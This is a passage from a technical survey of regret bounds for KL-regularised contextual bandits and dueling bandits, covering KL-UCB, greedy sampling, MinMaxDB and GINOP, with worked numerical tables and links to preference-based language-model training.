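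Ordinary regret is linear in the error instead. Suppose one answer is better by $\Delta$ but the learner believes it is worse by $\Delta$. A learner that maximises reward picks the wrong answer and loses $\Delta$. With a KL penalty and a uniform reference policy, the loss is $\Delta \tanh(\eta\Delta/2)$:

| True gap $\Delta$ | Ordinary loss | KL-regularised loss, $\eta = 2$ | KL-regularised loss, $\eta = 200$ |
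|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.000025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.00000025 | 0.000025 |

A KL penalty lowers regret by changing the shape of the objective. Expected reward alone is linear in the policy's probabilities, so its maximum is at a corner, where one action has probability 1, and a small error can move the learner to a different corner. The penalised objective is curved, with its maximum in the interior, and is almost flat near that maximum, so a slightly wrong policy loses very little.

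Estimation errors typically shrink like $1/\sqrt{t}$. If each round's loss is proportional to the error, the total loss grows like the sum of $1/\sqrt{t}$, which is about 630 after 100,000 rounds. If the loss is proportional to the squared error, the total grows like the sum of $1/t$, which is about 12 after the same number of rounds.

### KL-UCB and the role of optimism

This argument assumes that the errors shrink on the actions that matter, so the learner still has to explore. KL-UCB, the algorithm of Zhao and colleagues, does so through optimism. In each round:

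1. It fits a reward model $\hat f_t$ to the past data by least squares.
2. It adds a bonus $b_t(x,a) = \min(1, \beta u_t(x,a))$, where $u_t$ is the uncertainty from the definition of the eluder dimension and $\beta^2$ is of order $\log(NT/\delta)$.
3. It draws an action from the Gibbs policy for $\hat f_t + b_t$.

Under realizability and with random contexts, its KL-regularised regret is at most of order

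$$\eta\, d_{\mathcal{F}} \log(NT/\delta)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $d_{\mathcal{F}}$ is the eluder dimension, which itself grows with the logarithm of $T$ for linear models.

Earlier proofs for the same kind of algorithm gave only $\sqrt{T}$ regret because they bounded each round's regret by twice the expected bonus, as for ordinary UCB. That step discards the benefit of the penalty. The new proof bounds each round's regret by a multiple of the squared bonus. The eluder dimension directly limits the sum of squared uncertainties, so the proof does not need the Cauchy–Schwarz step that produced $\sqrt{T}$.

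Optimism makes the squared bonus usable. The exact formula for the loss contains variances under the intermediate policies $\pi_\lambda$, which can be very different from the learner's own policy, the only one it collects data under. Suppose $\eta = 10$, the reference policy is uniform, and the learner correctly values answer A at 0.5. Answer B is worth 1, but the learner estimates it at 0. The learner then shows B in 0.7% of rounds, whereas the optimal policy would show it in 99.3%, and it loses 0.49 per round. But $\eta/2$ times the expected squared error under the learner's own policy is only 0.03, far less than the loss.

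If B is instead worth 0 and the learner estimates it at 1, the loss is again 0.49 per round. But the learner now shows B almost all the time, so it soon collects enough data to correct the mistake. Adding the bonus ensures that, with high probability, all errors are overestimates like this one, which the learner soon corrects.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, give a short version of the argument. When $e$ is never negative, the expectation of $e^2$ under $\pi_\lambda$ can only rise with $\lambda$, because its derivative is $\eta$ times the covariance of $e^2$ and $e$. Its largest value is therefore the one under the learner's own policy. Since the optimistic reward exceeds the truth by at most twice the bonus,

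$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_t) \le \frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_t}[e^2] \le 2\eta\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_t}[b_t^2].$$

How much does this help at realistic horizons? A useful baseline is a learner that never learns and always follows the reference policy. That is the Gibbs policy for a constant reward, so its error $e$ varies by at most 1 across actions and has variance at most 1/4. By the integral formula it loses at most $\eta/8$ per round. The table compares this with KL-UCB for ten linear features and $\eta = 2$, including logarithms but no constants from the proofs:

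| Rounds | Ordinary optimistic bound | KL-UCB bound | Always following the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 47,000 | 45,000 | at most 25,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 680,000 | 93,000 | at most 2,500,000 |

At 100,000 rounds, the logarithmic bound guarantees less than not learning at all. Its advantage appears only at longer horizons.

Before this theorem, researchers had obtained the corresponding sample requirement of order $1/\varepsilon$ only for learners that explore without counting the reward they lose, or under a strong coverage assumption on the data. Zhao and colleagues need neither restriction. They also extend the result to tasks with $H$ decisions in a row, where the bound gains a factor of $H^2$ and requires a stronger assumption about the function class.

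### The exact rate for K actions

With $K$ unrelated actions and no contexts, the eluder dimension and $\log N$ are both of order $K \log T$, so the general theorem gives a bound of $\eta K^2 \log^2 T$. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, improve this to

$$\eta K \log^2 T,$$

leaving out logarithms of $K$ and $1/\delta$, and prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order $\eta K \log(T/(\eta^2 K))$ on some problem. Both results apply when $\eta$ is at most $\sqrt{T/K}$. For larger $\eta$, the regret returns to $\sqrt{KT}$ up to logarithms.

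The algorithm is again KL-UCB, with the usual UCB bonus. After $n$ plays of an action, its squared bonus is proportional to $1/n$, so each action contributes about $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, or $\ln T$, and $K$ actions contribute $K \ln T$. The second logarithm comes from the width of the confidence intervals. The regret bound contains the expected squared bonus under the policy, but this sum counts only the actions the learner drew. A standard inequality would allow the two to differ by $\sqrt{T}$, which is much larger than the logarithm. Ji and colleagues therefore use an inequality that depends on the variance of the difference, which shrinks as the bonuses do, and apply it separately at $\log_2 T$ possible sizes of the total.

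The threshold $\sqrt{T/K}$ follows from the quadratic approximation. The loss becomes quadratic only once $\eta$ times the error in the estimated reward is below about 1. After $T$ rounds, the learner can typically estimate an action's reward to within about $\sqrt{K/T}$, so for $\eta$ above $\sqrt{T/K}$ the run ends before the loss becomes quadratic.

The lower bound for ordinary bandits uses a problem in which one action is slightly better than it looks, but the KL-penalized setting needs a different construction. With a strong penalty and a uniform reference policy, every sensible policy gives that action a probability of only about $1/K$, so misjudging it adds only about $\eta\Delta^2/K$ to the regret. Ji and colleagues instead make half of the actions uncertain, each with a reward of $1/2 + \Delta$ or $1/2 - \Delta$. If $\Delta$ is about $\sqrt{K/t}$, the learner still cannot reliably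 tell these values apart by round $t$ for a constant fraction of the actions. Together, these errors add regret of order $\eta K/t$ in round $t$, and summing over rounds gives the $\log T$ factor. Because $\Delta$ changes with $t$, this argument would need a new problem in every round. The proof avoids that by drawing the rewards from a continuous interval, so that at every stage some values are still too close to tell apart.

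For $K = 10$ and $T = 100{,}000$, the threshold is $\eta = 100$. The UCB argument for ordinary regret also works with a penalty of any strength, so the upper bound is the smaller of $\eta K \ln^2 T$ and $\sqrt{KT \ln T}$. Without constants or logarithms of $K$, the bounds are:

| $\eta$ | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 130 |
| 1 | 92 | 1,300 |
| 10 | 460 | 3,400 |
| 100 or more | 1,000 | 3,400 |

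The upper bound stops improving on $\sqrt{KT \ln T}$ at $\eta \approx 2.6$, well below the threshold of 100. Ji and colleagues conjecture that the extra logarithm arises because the bound must hold with high probability, and that a bound on expected regret could avoid it.

They also simulated four actions with rewards $\Delta$, $2\Delta$, 0 and 0 over a million rounds. To approximate the worst case, they varied $\Delta$ for each $\eta$ and recorded the highest regret in each round. Without a penalty, this regret grew like $\sqrt{t}$ after the first hundred rounds. With $\eta$ set to 5, 20, 100 or 500, growth slowed gradually, and it slowed most at $\eta = 5$. The theoretical threshold in this setup is 500.

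### Greedy sampling

Under a strong penalty, the learner may not need a bonus, because the reference policy keeps it trying every action. In the earlier example of two answer styles, style A always earns 0.5. If style B earns 0 on its first showing, a learner that always shows the style with the higher average never shows B again. A learner that draws from the estimated Gibbs policy, with a uniform reference policy, still shows B with probability $1/(1 + e^{\eta/2})$. That is 38% of the time for $\eta = 1$, about once in 150 rounds for $\eta = 10$, and about once in 3.3 million rounds for $\eta = 30$.

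This rule is called greedy sampling. Wang and colleagues proved in September 2026 that, under realizability and with random contexts, its KL-regularised regret is at most of order

$$\eta\, e^{2\eta} \log T\, \log(NT/\delta)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The bound contains neither the number of actions nor the eluder dimension. The proof has three steps:

1. By the variance argument, the regret of round $t$ is at most $\eta$ times the expected squared error of $\hat f_t$ under some Gibbs policy between the learner's and the optimal one.
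2. Least squares guarantees that the expected squared errors of $\hat f_t$ under all $t-1$ past policies add up to at most $72\ln(2NT^3/\delta)$. When rewards lie in $[0,1]$, every Gibbs policy gives each action between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$ times its reference probability. The probabilities of an action under any two such policies therefore differ by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta}$. So the error under the intermediate policy is at most $e^{2\eta}$ times the average past error, or $72 e^{2\eta}\ln(2NT^3/\delta)/(t-1)$.
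3. The sum of $1/(t-1)$ over rounds is at most $1 + \ln T$.

Step 2 makes optimism unnecessary because, even if an intermediate policy favours actions that the learner now rarely takes, the learner has tried each of them at least $e^{-2\eta}$ times as often as that policy would. This step requires prompts to be drawn at random, because the average error on past prompts has to predict the error on the next one.

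Leaving out the bonus helps the learner in the example with one rival model per context, where ordinary optimism fails. When KL-UCB caps optimistic rewards at 1, it assigns a reward of 1 to both the good action (worth 1/2) and the bad one (worth 0) in every new context, so it falls back on the reference policy there. With a uniform reference policy and $\eta = 1$, this adds 0.03 to the regret each time. Greedy sampling acts on one fitted model, which is wrong in at most one context, so with 10,000 equally likely contexts it makes a mistake in at most about one round in 10,000.

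Ignoring constants, greedy sampling has the better bound when $e^{2\eta}\ln T$ is below the eluder dimension. For ten linear features and 100,000 rounds, this means $\eta$ must be below about 1.4. For a class with an eluder dimension of 10,000, the limit is 3.4, so the limit grows slowly with the eluder dimension.

The constants delay any guarantee further. A learner could lose $\eta T/8$ by always following the reference policy. For a million models and $\delta = 0.01$, the full bound falls below that amount only after about 4.5 million rounds if $\eta = 1$, and about 29 billion if $\eta = 5$.

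Wang and colleagues compared greedy sampling with KL-UCB on a synthetic problem with three contexts, three actions and five candidate models. They ran each algorithm for 5,000 rounds with ten random seeds, at ten values of $\eta$ from 0.5 to 2,000. Greedy sampling had substantially lower regret at small and moderate values of $\eta$. As $\eta$ grew, the greedy policy became concentrated and could stay on inferior actions, and KL-UCB eventually had lower regret.

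This crossover goes in the direction the theory predicts, but the bounds predict its location poorly. At $\eta = 3$, $e^{2\eta}\ln T$ is about 3,400, while the eluder dimension is below 70 because there are only nine context-action pairs. At $\eta = 10$, the factor $e^{2\eta}$ alone is 485 million. The problem is also too small to show how either method would perform with a rich model class, where avoiding the eluder dimension would matter most.

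### What happens to ordinary regret

A learner can have zero KL-regularised regret and still lose reward in every round. In the example with true rewards of 0.6 and 0.4 and $\eta = 2$, the optimal policy for the KL-regularised objective shows the worse answer 40% of the time, so its ordinary regret over 100,000 rounds is about 8,000.

To bound ordinary regret in general, let $p$ be the least probability that the reference policy gives to a best action in any context. A policy that always plays this action has a KL penalty of at most $\ln(1/p)/\eta$. Since $\pi^*$ has the highest penalised value,

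$$J(\pi^*) \ge \max_a f^*(x,a) - \frac{\ln(1/p)}{\eta}.$$

The learner's expected reward is at least $J(\pi_t)$, because the penalty is never negative. Subtracting it from the best reward and summing over rounds gives

$$\text{ordinary regret} \le \text{KL-regularised regret} + \frac{T\ln(1/p)}{\eta}.$$

At a fixed $\eta$, the last term is linear in $T$. With ten actions, a uniform reference policy and $\eta = 10$, it is 0.23 per round. A larger $\eta$ reduces it but raises the bound on KL-regularised regret. If that bound is $\eta C$, where $C$ stands for $d_{\mathcal{F}}\log(NT)$ or $K\log^2 T$, the sum is smallest at

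$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{T\ln(1/p)}{C}}, \qquad \text{where it equals} \quad 2\sqrt{C\,T\ln(1/p)}.$$

The result is a $\sqrt{T}$ bound again. For ten actions and 100,000 rounds, leaving out logarithms of $T$, the best $\eta$ is about 150, which is above the threshold of 100 where KL-regularised regret also grows like $\sqrt{T}$. No tuning could make ordinary regret logarithmic, because its lower bound of order $\sqrt{KT}$ applies to every algorithm, including those that use a KL penalty internally. The logarithmic rate therefore comes from measuring regret on the KL-regularised objective, which does not make it easier to find the action with the highest reward.

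KL-regularised regret measures the relevant loss if a developer values staying close to the reference policy, for instance because doing so preserves other abilities. If the penalty only serves to stabilise training, ordinary regret is more relevant.

Zhao and colleagues think the logarithmic rate matches practical experience, in which large language models improve substantially with tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps. The theorem is consistent with that experience but is weak evidence that the logarithmic rate explains it. A strong penalty also leaves less to learn, since the optimal policy's value exceeds the reference policy's by at most $\eta/8$.

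For language models, the term $\ln(1/p)/\eta$ can be large. A response of 100 tokens that each have probability 0.5 has $\ln(1/p) = 69$, so $\eta$ would have to be about 690 to reduce the term to 0.1 per round. Usually many responses are nearly as good as the best one, and the same argument works with their combined probability as $p$, if we add the small difference in reward to the regret. If one response in a thousand from the reference policy is good enough, $\eta = 69$ suffices. At that value, the factor $e^{2\eta}$ in the greedy-sampling bound is about $10^{60}$. The KL-UCB bound grows only linearly in $\eta$, but it requires a reward model class with a small eluder dimension.

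## Learning from comparisons instead of rewards

A contextual dueling bandit learns from comparisons between two actions instead of scores. In each round $t$:

1. The learner observes a context $x_t$.
2. It picks two actions, $a_t$ and $b_t$.
3. It observes an outcome $o_t$, which is 1 if $a_t$ wins and 0 if $b_t$ wins.

Without a KL penalty, the aim is again to choose actions with high reward, but the learner never sees a reward.

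### Two models of preference

A general preference model gives each pair of actions a win probability in each context. The only restriction is that the probabilities of $a$ beating $b$ and of $b$ beating $a$ add up to 1, so preferences can form cycles. For example, raters might prefer a thorough answer to a brief one, a brief one to a funny one, and a funny one to a thorough one.

The Bradley–Terry model rules out cycles by deriving every win probability from a reward function:

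$$P(a \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \sigma\big(f^*(x,a) - f^*(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

A reward difference of 1 gives a win probability of 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. So if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. The model also fixes the unit of reward, since each extra unit multiplies the odds of winning by $e$ (about 2.7). Rewards therefore don't have to lie between 0 and 1, and the theory usually lets them range from $-S$ to $S$.

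### What a comparison reveals

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 3 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no win probability, so the shift cannot be detected from any number of comparisons. The shift doesn't change regret either, because regret also depends only on reward differences between answers to the same prompt.

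The usual way to fit a reward model $f$ is maximum likelihood, which picks the model that gives the observed outcomes the highest probability. Write $\Delta_f$ for the difference in reward that $f$ predicts between the two actions in a comparison. The fitted model minimises the total log-loss

$$L_t(f) = -\sum_{i<t} \Big[ o_i \ln \sigma(\Delta_f(x_i,a_i,b_i)) + (1-o_i)\ln\big(1-\sigma(\Delta_f(x_i,a_i,b_i))\big)\Big].$$

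If A beats B in 75 of 100 comparisons and the learner has no other data, the estimated difference is $\ln(75/25) \approx 1.1$. If A wins all 100, a larger difference always fits better, so only the limit $S$ keeps the estimate finite.

The precision of the estimate depends on how steep the logistic curve is at the true difference $u$. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (2026) gives the slope as

$$\sigma'(u) = \sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u)) = \frac{1}{2 + e^{u} + e^{-u}}.$$

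After $n$ comparisons of the same pair, the standard error of the estimated difference is about $1/\sqrt{n\,\sigma'(u)}$. The table shows how many comparisons bring it down to 0.5:

| True reward difference | Win probability | Slope | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 88,000 |

A few lopsided comparisons are enough to show which action is better, but they give very little information about the size of the gap, which the learner uses to predict other comparisons. Suppose a correct answer is worth 8 more than a wrong one, and adding an example is worth either 1 or 2. When raters compare a correct answer that has an example with a wrong answer that has none, the gap is 9 or 10. In either case, the correct answer would probably win all of a thousand such comparisons. Between two correct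 answers, only one of which has an example, the answer with the example wins with probability 73% or 88%, and fifty comparisons are usually enough to tell whether the example is worth 1 or 2.

The curvature constant $\kappa$ is again the inverse of the smallest slope, but the slope now depends on the difference between two rewards. With rewards from $-S$ to $S$, differences go up to $2S$, so

$$\kappa = 2 + e^{2S} + e^{-2S}.$$

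This factor is about 22,000 for rewards in $[-5,5]$, about 57 for $[-2,2]$, and 5.1 for $[0,1]$. It also appears in bounds for several methods for training language models.

### Average, weak and best-response regret

When a learner chooses two actions per round, regret can be defined in several ways. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) gives the two standard definitions for reward-based models. Average regret is the best action's reward minus the mean reward of the two chosen actions. Weak regret subtracts only the reward of the better of the two.

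A general preference model has no rewards, so Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, define regret by what an opponent could achieve. Let $m(a,b)$ be the margin of $a$ over $b$, meaning its chance of winning minus its chance of losing. The best-response regret of a round is

$$\max_{a'}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{2}\,m(a',a_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,m(a',b_t)\Big],$$

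where the expectation is over the learner's random choice of actions.

These measures can rank two learners differently. Suppose answers A, B, C and D have Bradley–Terry rewards of 2, 0.5, 0.5 and −2. One learner always compares A with D, and another always compares B with C:

| Regret per round | A against D | B against C |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Weak | 0 | 1.5 |
| Best-response | 0.48 | 0.64 |

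Average regret is lower for the learner that compares B with C, while the other two measures are lower for the one that compares A with D. Best-response regret penalises D's low reward less because win probabilities level off. A already beats D 98% of the time, so making D worse could add only two percentage points. Average regret is the natural choice if users have to read both answers, and weak regret if they take the better one.

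### Linear rewards and the factor κ

Much of the early theory assumes that rewards are linear in $d$ known features. Saha's 2021 algorithm keeps a set of actions that could still be the best and compares the pair whose difference in reward is most uncertain. A 2022 algorithm by Bengs and colleagues picks the action with the highest estimated reward and compares it with a strong opponent. According to Ben Yahmed and colleagues, both algorithms have regret of order $\kappa d\sqrt{T}$.

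The factor $\kappa$ comes from converting errors in win probabilities into errors in rewards. Where the logistic curve is steepest, an error of 0.001 in a win probability corresponds to an error of 0.004 in the reward difference. The proofs use the smallest slope throughout, so with $\kappa = 22{,}000$ they allow for an error of 22 in the reward difference, which is more than the whole range of possible differences. With ten features and 100,000 rounds, $\kappa d\sqrt{T}$ is about 70 million. Average regret can't exceed 10 per round, or 1 million in total, so the bound becomes informative only after about 480 million rounds.

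Di, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, replace $T$ with the sum of the outcomes' variances. If $\kappa$ is treated as a constant, their bound is of order

$$d\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{Var}(o_t)} + d,$$

which is much smaller than $d\sqrt{T}$ when raters nearly always agree. Their algorithm sorts comparisons into layers of increasing precision and drops actions that look clearly inferior at one layer before moving to the next. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, the advantage fades as the learner improves. A learner with low average regret mostly compares actions of nearly equal reward, where the outcome is close to a coin flip and its variance is near the maximum of 1/4. The sum then grows like $T/4$.

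### A regression method for general preferences

Saha and Krishnamurthy avoid $\kappa$ by predicting win margins instead of rewards. Their algorithm, MinMaxDB, extends SquareCB to comparisons and also covers cyclic preferences.

When preferences form a cycle, the learner has to randomise. In the example of the thorough, brief and funny answers, if the preferred answer always wins, then a predictable learner can be beaten every time by another answer. If the learner instead picks each answer with probability 1/3, every opposing answer wins half of its comparisons on average, so the learner's best-response regret is zero. This is also why the definition averages over the learner's random choice. If regret were computed from the two actions the learner drew, no algorithm could keep it sublinear in general.

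In each round, MinMaxDB proceeds as follows:

1. An online regression oracle predicts the margin $\hat m(a,b)$ for every pair of actions in the current context.
2. The algorithm finds probabilities $p$ such that every action $a$ satisfies
$$\sum_{b} \hat m(a,b)\,p(b) + \frac{2}{\gamma\,p(a)} \le \frac{5K}{\gamma}.$$
3. It draws both actions independently from $p$, and the oracle learns from the outcome.

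The sum in step 2 is the predicted margin of $a$ over the learner's mixture of actions. If $a$ loses to the mixture by a predicted margin $s$, the condition requires $p(a)$ to be at least $2/(5K + \gamma s)$. The learner can therefore give an action a low probability only if the oracle predicts that it will lose by a large margin, as in inverse gap weighting. Saha and Krishnamurthy prove that suitable probabilities always exist when $\gamma$ is at least $2K$. Finding them is a convex problem with $K$ unknowns.

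Under realizability, best-response regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT\log N}$, the same rate as with scores. Without contexts or any assumption on the preferences, however, the class has to cover every matrix of win probabilities, and the bound becomes $\sqrt{K^3T}$. For ten actions and 100,000 rounds, this is 10,000, while $\sqrt{KT}$ is 1,000. Two copies of an adversarial bandit algorithm playing against each other achieve the $\sqrt{KT}$ rate.

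Running two copies of Exp4 against each other in a similar way handles contexts without realizability, but each copy has to store a weight for every policy. Saha and Krishnamurthy argue that the standard ways to replace these weights with an optimisation oracle will not carry over to comparisons. Those methods estimate the regret of every policy, and collecting the necessary data through comparisons would itself incur large regret.

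For Bradley–Terry rewards, their bound also limits average regret, without a factor of $\kappa$. If an action's reward is $u$ below the best, the best action beats it by a margin of $\tanh(u/2)$, which is at least about $u/10$ for $u$ between 0 and 10. So with rewards in $[-5,5]$, average regret is at most about ten times best-response regret. For ten actions, a million models and 100,000 rounds, the bound on average regret is about 37,000, ignoring constants, out of a possible 1 million. The exponential factor is therefore avoidable when there are few actions, though the bound still grows with $\sqrt{K}$.

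### GINOP's choice of pairs

Ben Yahmed and colleagues published an algorithm in September 2026 that needs no factor of $\sqrt{K}$ and works for general classes of reward functions. Their setting has a fixed set of actions and no contexts. The algorithm, GINOP, fits a reward model $\hat f_t$ by maximum likelihood and keeps every model whose total log-loss is close to the minimum. For each pair it computes $\omega_t(a,b)$, the largest disagreement between any two remaining models about the difference in reward between $a$ and $b$. It then compares the pair with the highest value of

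$$\hat f_t(a) + \hat f_t(b) + \omega_t(a,b).$$

Suppose the estimated rewards of three answers are 1.0 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.2 for C:

| Pair | Sum of estimates | Early $\omega$ | Early score | Later $\omega$ | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| A and B | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| A and C | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| B and C | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

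GINOP first compares A with C, because the models' predictions differ most for that pair. Once those predictions mostly match, it compares A with B. When the uncertainty about A and B falls below 0.2, it compares A with itself.

Most earlier methods choose the two actions one after the other or first narrow the set of candidates. Di and colleagues already used a joint rule of this form, but only in rounds where all remaining pairs had low uncertainty.

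The joint choice leads to a short regret bound. Since GINOP preferred the pair $(a_t,b_t)$ to the pair $(a^*,b_t)$,

$$\hat f_t(a^*) - \hat f_t(a_t) \le \omega_t(a_t,b_t) - \omega_t(a^*,b_t),$$

and the same holds with $a_t$ and $b_t$ exchanged. As long as the true model is among the remaining ones, the true gap between $a^*$ and $a_t$ exceeds the estimated gap by at most $\omega_t(a^*,a_t)$, and likewise for $b_t$. Adding everything up cancels all the terms that involve $a^*$, so the average regret of the round is at most $\omega_t(a_t,b_t)$. In particular, if GINOP compares an action with itself, that action is the best one, because its $\omega_t$ is zero.

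### The locally sensitive eluder dimension

To bound the sum of the disagreements, Ben Yahmed and colleagues define an eluder dimension that takes the slope of the logistic curve into account. Let $D_f(z)$ be the expected log-loss of a model $f$ on a pair $z$ minus that of the true model. After earlier pairs $z_1, \dots, z_n$, a new pair $z$ counts as a surprise at scale $\varepsilon$ if some model $f$ satisfies

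$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_f(z_j) \le \varepsilon^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma'(\Delta_{f^*}(z))\,\big(\Delta_{f^*}(z) - \Delta_f(z)\big)^2 > \varepsilon^2.$$

The dimension $d_\sigma$ is the length of the longest sequence in which every pair is a surprise, for any scale above a chosen minimum.

The slope in the second condition reduces the weight of errors on lopsided pairs. Suppose the true difference is 10 and a model predicts −10. Its excess log-loss on that pair is about 10, but its squared error of 400, multiplied by the slope, is only 0.018. This error counts as a large surprise in a global dimension based on excess loss, which is how that dimension can grow exponentially with $S$. For linear rewards, $d_\sigma$ is of order $d\log(1+1/\varepsilon)$, times a factor that grows only about linearly in $S$.

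The localised dimension of Bakhtiari and colleagues addresses the same problem by counting only small surprises. Ben Yahmed and colleagues criticise its original version, which considered only models close to the truth on every action. An analysis using that version must also count the rounds in which the learner's model is not close to the truth on every action, but the original proof counted only those in which the model was wrong about the action played. A model can be right about every action the learner plays and wrong about another one in every round, so the number of omitted rounds could grow linearly with $T$.

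Bakhtiari and colleagues have since published a corrected version, in which they thank Marc Abeille, one of GINOP's inventors, for pointing out a serious error. They state that the main results still hold. The new definition limits the size of the excess loss rather than the set of models. The analysis then needs to count only the rounds in which the model's excess loss on the action played is large, and past data do limit how often that happens. The criticism therefore applies only to the original version.

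### Why the leading term does not contain κ

GINOP's average regret is, up to logarithms of $T$, at most of order

$$2\sqrt{d_\sigma\,T\log N} + \kappa\,d_\sigma^2\log N.$$

The factor of 2 is $1/\sqrt{1/4}$, where 1/4 is the slope of the logistic curve at the optimal pair. Average regret is zero only if both actions are optimal, so the optimal pair is the best action compared with itself. The reward difference is then 0, so each side wins half the time and the slope is $\frac12 \times \frac12 = \frac14$, its highest possible value.

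The proof also uses the slope near the optimum. If the average regret of a round is $\rho_t$, the rewards of the two actions differ by at most $2\rho_t$. The slope changes by at most 1/4 per unit of reward, so

$$\frac14 \le \sigma'(\Delta_{f^*}(a_t,b_t)) + \frac{\rho_t}{2}.$$

Outcomes in low-regret rounds are therefore nearly as informative as possible, and these rounds lead to the first term of the bound. For the rest of the bound, the proof uses the smallest slope only to bound the sum of $\omega_t^2$, which grows logarithmically with $T$, so $\kappa$ does not multiply $\sqrt{T}$.

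*Learning What to Recommend* (Liu, Bakhtiari and Ayoub, 2026) studies a learner that tries one action at a time and observes a success or failure, with the probability of success given by a logistic function. The actions with the highest immediate reward need not be the most useful for finding the best one, because they may lie on a flat part of the logistic curve.

The argument also fails for weak regret. A learner that always compares the best answer with a terrible one has no weak regret, but its comparisons stay on the flat part of the curve. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* that an analysis should control the regret of both actions even if only one of them matters to the user.

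### Are comparisons as efficient as scores?

Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is statistically as efficient as learning from direct rewards. For linear rewards, their regret bound is of order $2d\sqrt{T} + \kappa d^3$. The leading term matches the known lower bound for dueling bandits and grows at the same rate as with direct rewards, so the conclusion is right about how regret grows in the long run.

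Near the optimum, where the answers being compared have similar rewards, a comparison can carry about three-quarters as much information as a numerical score difference. Suppose a rater gives each answer a noisy private score and reports only which score is higher. This produces Bradley–Terry outcomes if the noise in the difference between the scores follows a logistic distribution. If the rater revealed that difference, each observation would carry Fisher information of 1/3 about the reward gap $u$. A comparison alone carries $\sigma'(u)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and this is 1/4 when the rewards are equal. The learner then needs only a third more observations to reach the same precision. For a reward gap of 10, it needs about 7,300 times as many.

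The early rounds, before the learner has found good actions, are therefore where comparisons could be much worse than scores. In the bound, this appears as the term $\kappa d^3$. The table shows when the leading term overtakes it for ten features, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Rewards | $\kappa$ | $\kappa d^3$ | Rounds until $2d\sqrt{T}$ is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 5.1 | 5,100 | 65,000 |
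| −2 to 2 | 57 | 57,000 | 8 million |
| −5 to 5 | 22,000 | 22 million | $1.2 \times 10^{12}$ |

For rewards in $[-5,5]$, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret until about 2 million rounds. That is far fewer than the 480 million for $\kappa d\sqrt{T}$, but it doesn't show that comparisons are as efficient as scores at ordinary horizons. GINOP's actual regret may be far lower than the bound. With few actions, the regression method already has a better guarantee. For 30 actions and 100,000 rounds, ten times $\sqrt{dKT}$ is about 55,000, so much of the 22 million probably comes from the method of proof.

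The known regret bounds are larger when the prompt changes between rounds. Zhang and colleagues allow a new context in every round. Their algorithm, SI-CDB, picks the action with the highest estimated reward, then optimistically chooses a second action to compare with it. For linear rewards, its regret is of order $d\sqrt{ST} + d^2S^2\kappa^2$. With ten features and $S = 5$, the leading term exceeds the second only after about $3 \times 10^{21}$ rounds. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2025 algorithm by Di and colleagues had already achieved a leading term without $\kappa$ for linear rewards with contexts.

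Both GINOP and SI-CDB have to search over actions and all plausible reward models in every round, and no efficient exact method is known for general classes.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues tested GINOP with 30 actions over 2,000 rounds and averaged the results over 20 trials. With linear rewards and 10, 15 or 20 features, it had lower regret than the algorithms of Saha and of Bengs and colleagues, and lower regret than a version of feel-good Thompson sampling for comparisons. It also beat two neural-network methods on a cosine-shaped reward function. On the Ackley function, a standard test problem with many local optima, it beat two of three kernel methods and did about as well as the third, MR-LPF. MR-LPF is the only competitor whose regret bound does not depend on $\kappa$, which supports the explanation that the others lose reward by exploring as if every comparison were nearly uninformative.

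The theorem cannot explain these results, because $\kappa d^3$ can exceed the largest possible regret. The linear tests used rewards between −2 and 2, so $\kappa$ was at most 57 and total regret over 2,000 rounds was at most 8,000. Even with ten features, $\kappa d^3$ can be as large as 57,000. The linear tests also do not show how the algorithms compare when $\kappa$ is in the thousands, where the older bounds are weakest.

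## Regret with comparisons and a KL penalty together

In online preference training, raters only compare responses, and the objective penalises departures from the reference policy. Regret can still grow logarithmically with $T$, but the known bounds for the simplest algorithm grow exponentially with $\eta$.

### Two objectives

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the objective is the same KL-regularised value $J(\pi)$ as with score feedback, and its optimum is the Gibbs policy for the true reward function. Comparisons only change how the learner estimates that function. The theorems in this setting assume rewards between 0 and 1.

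A general preference model has no reward function, so the objective becomes a game between two policies. Write $P^*(\pi,\pi')$ for the chance that a response from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$, averaged over prompts. The value of the game is

$$J(\pi,\pi') = P^*(\pi,\pi') - \frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \frac{1}{\eta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

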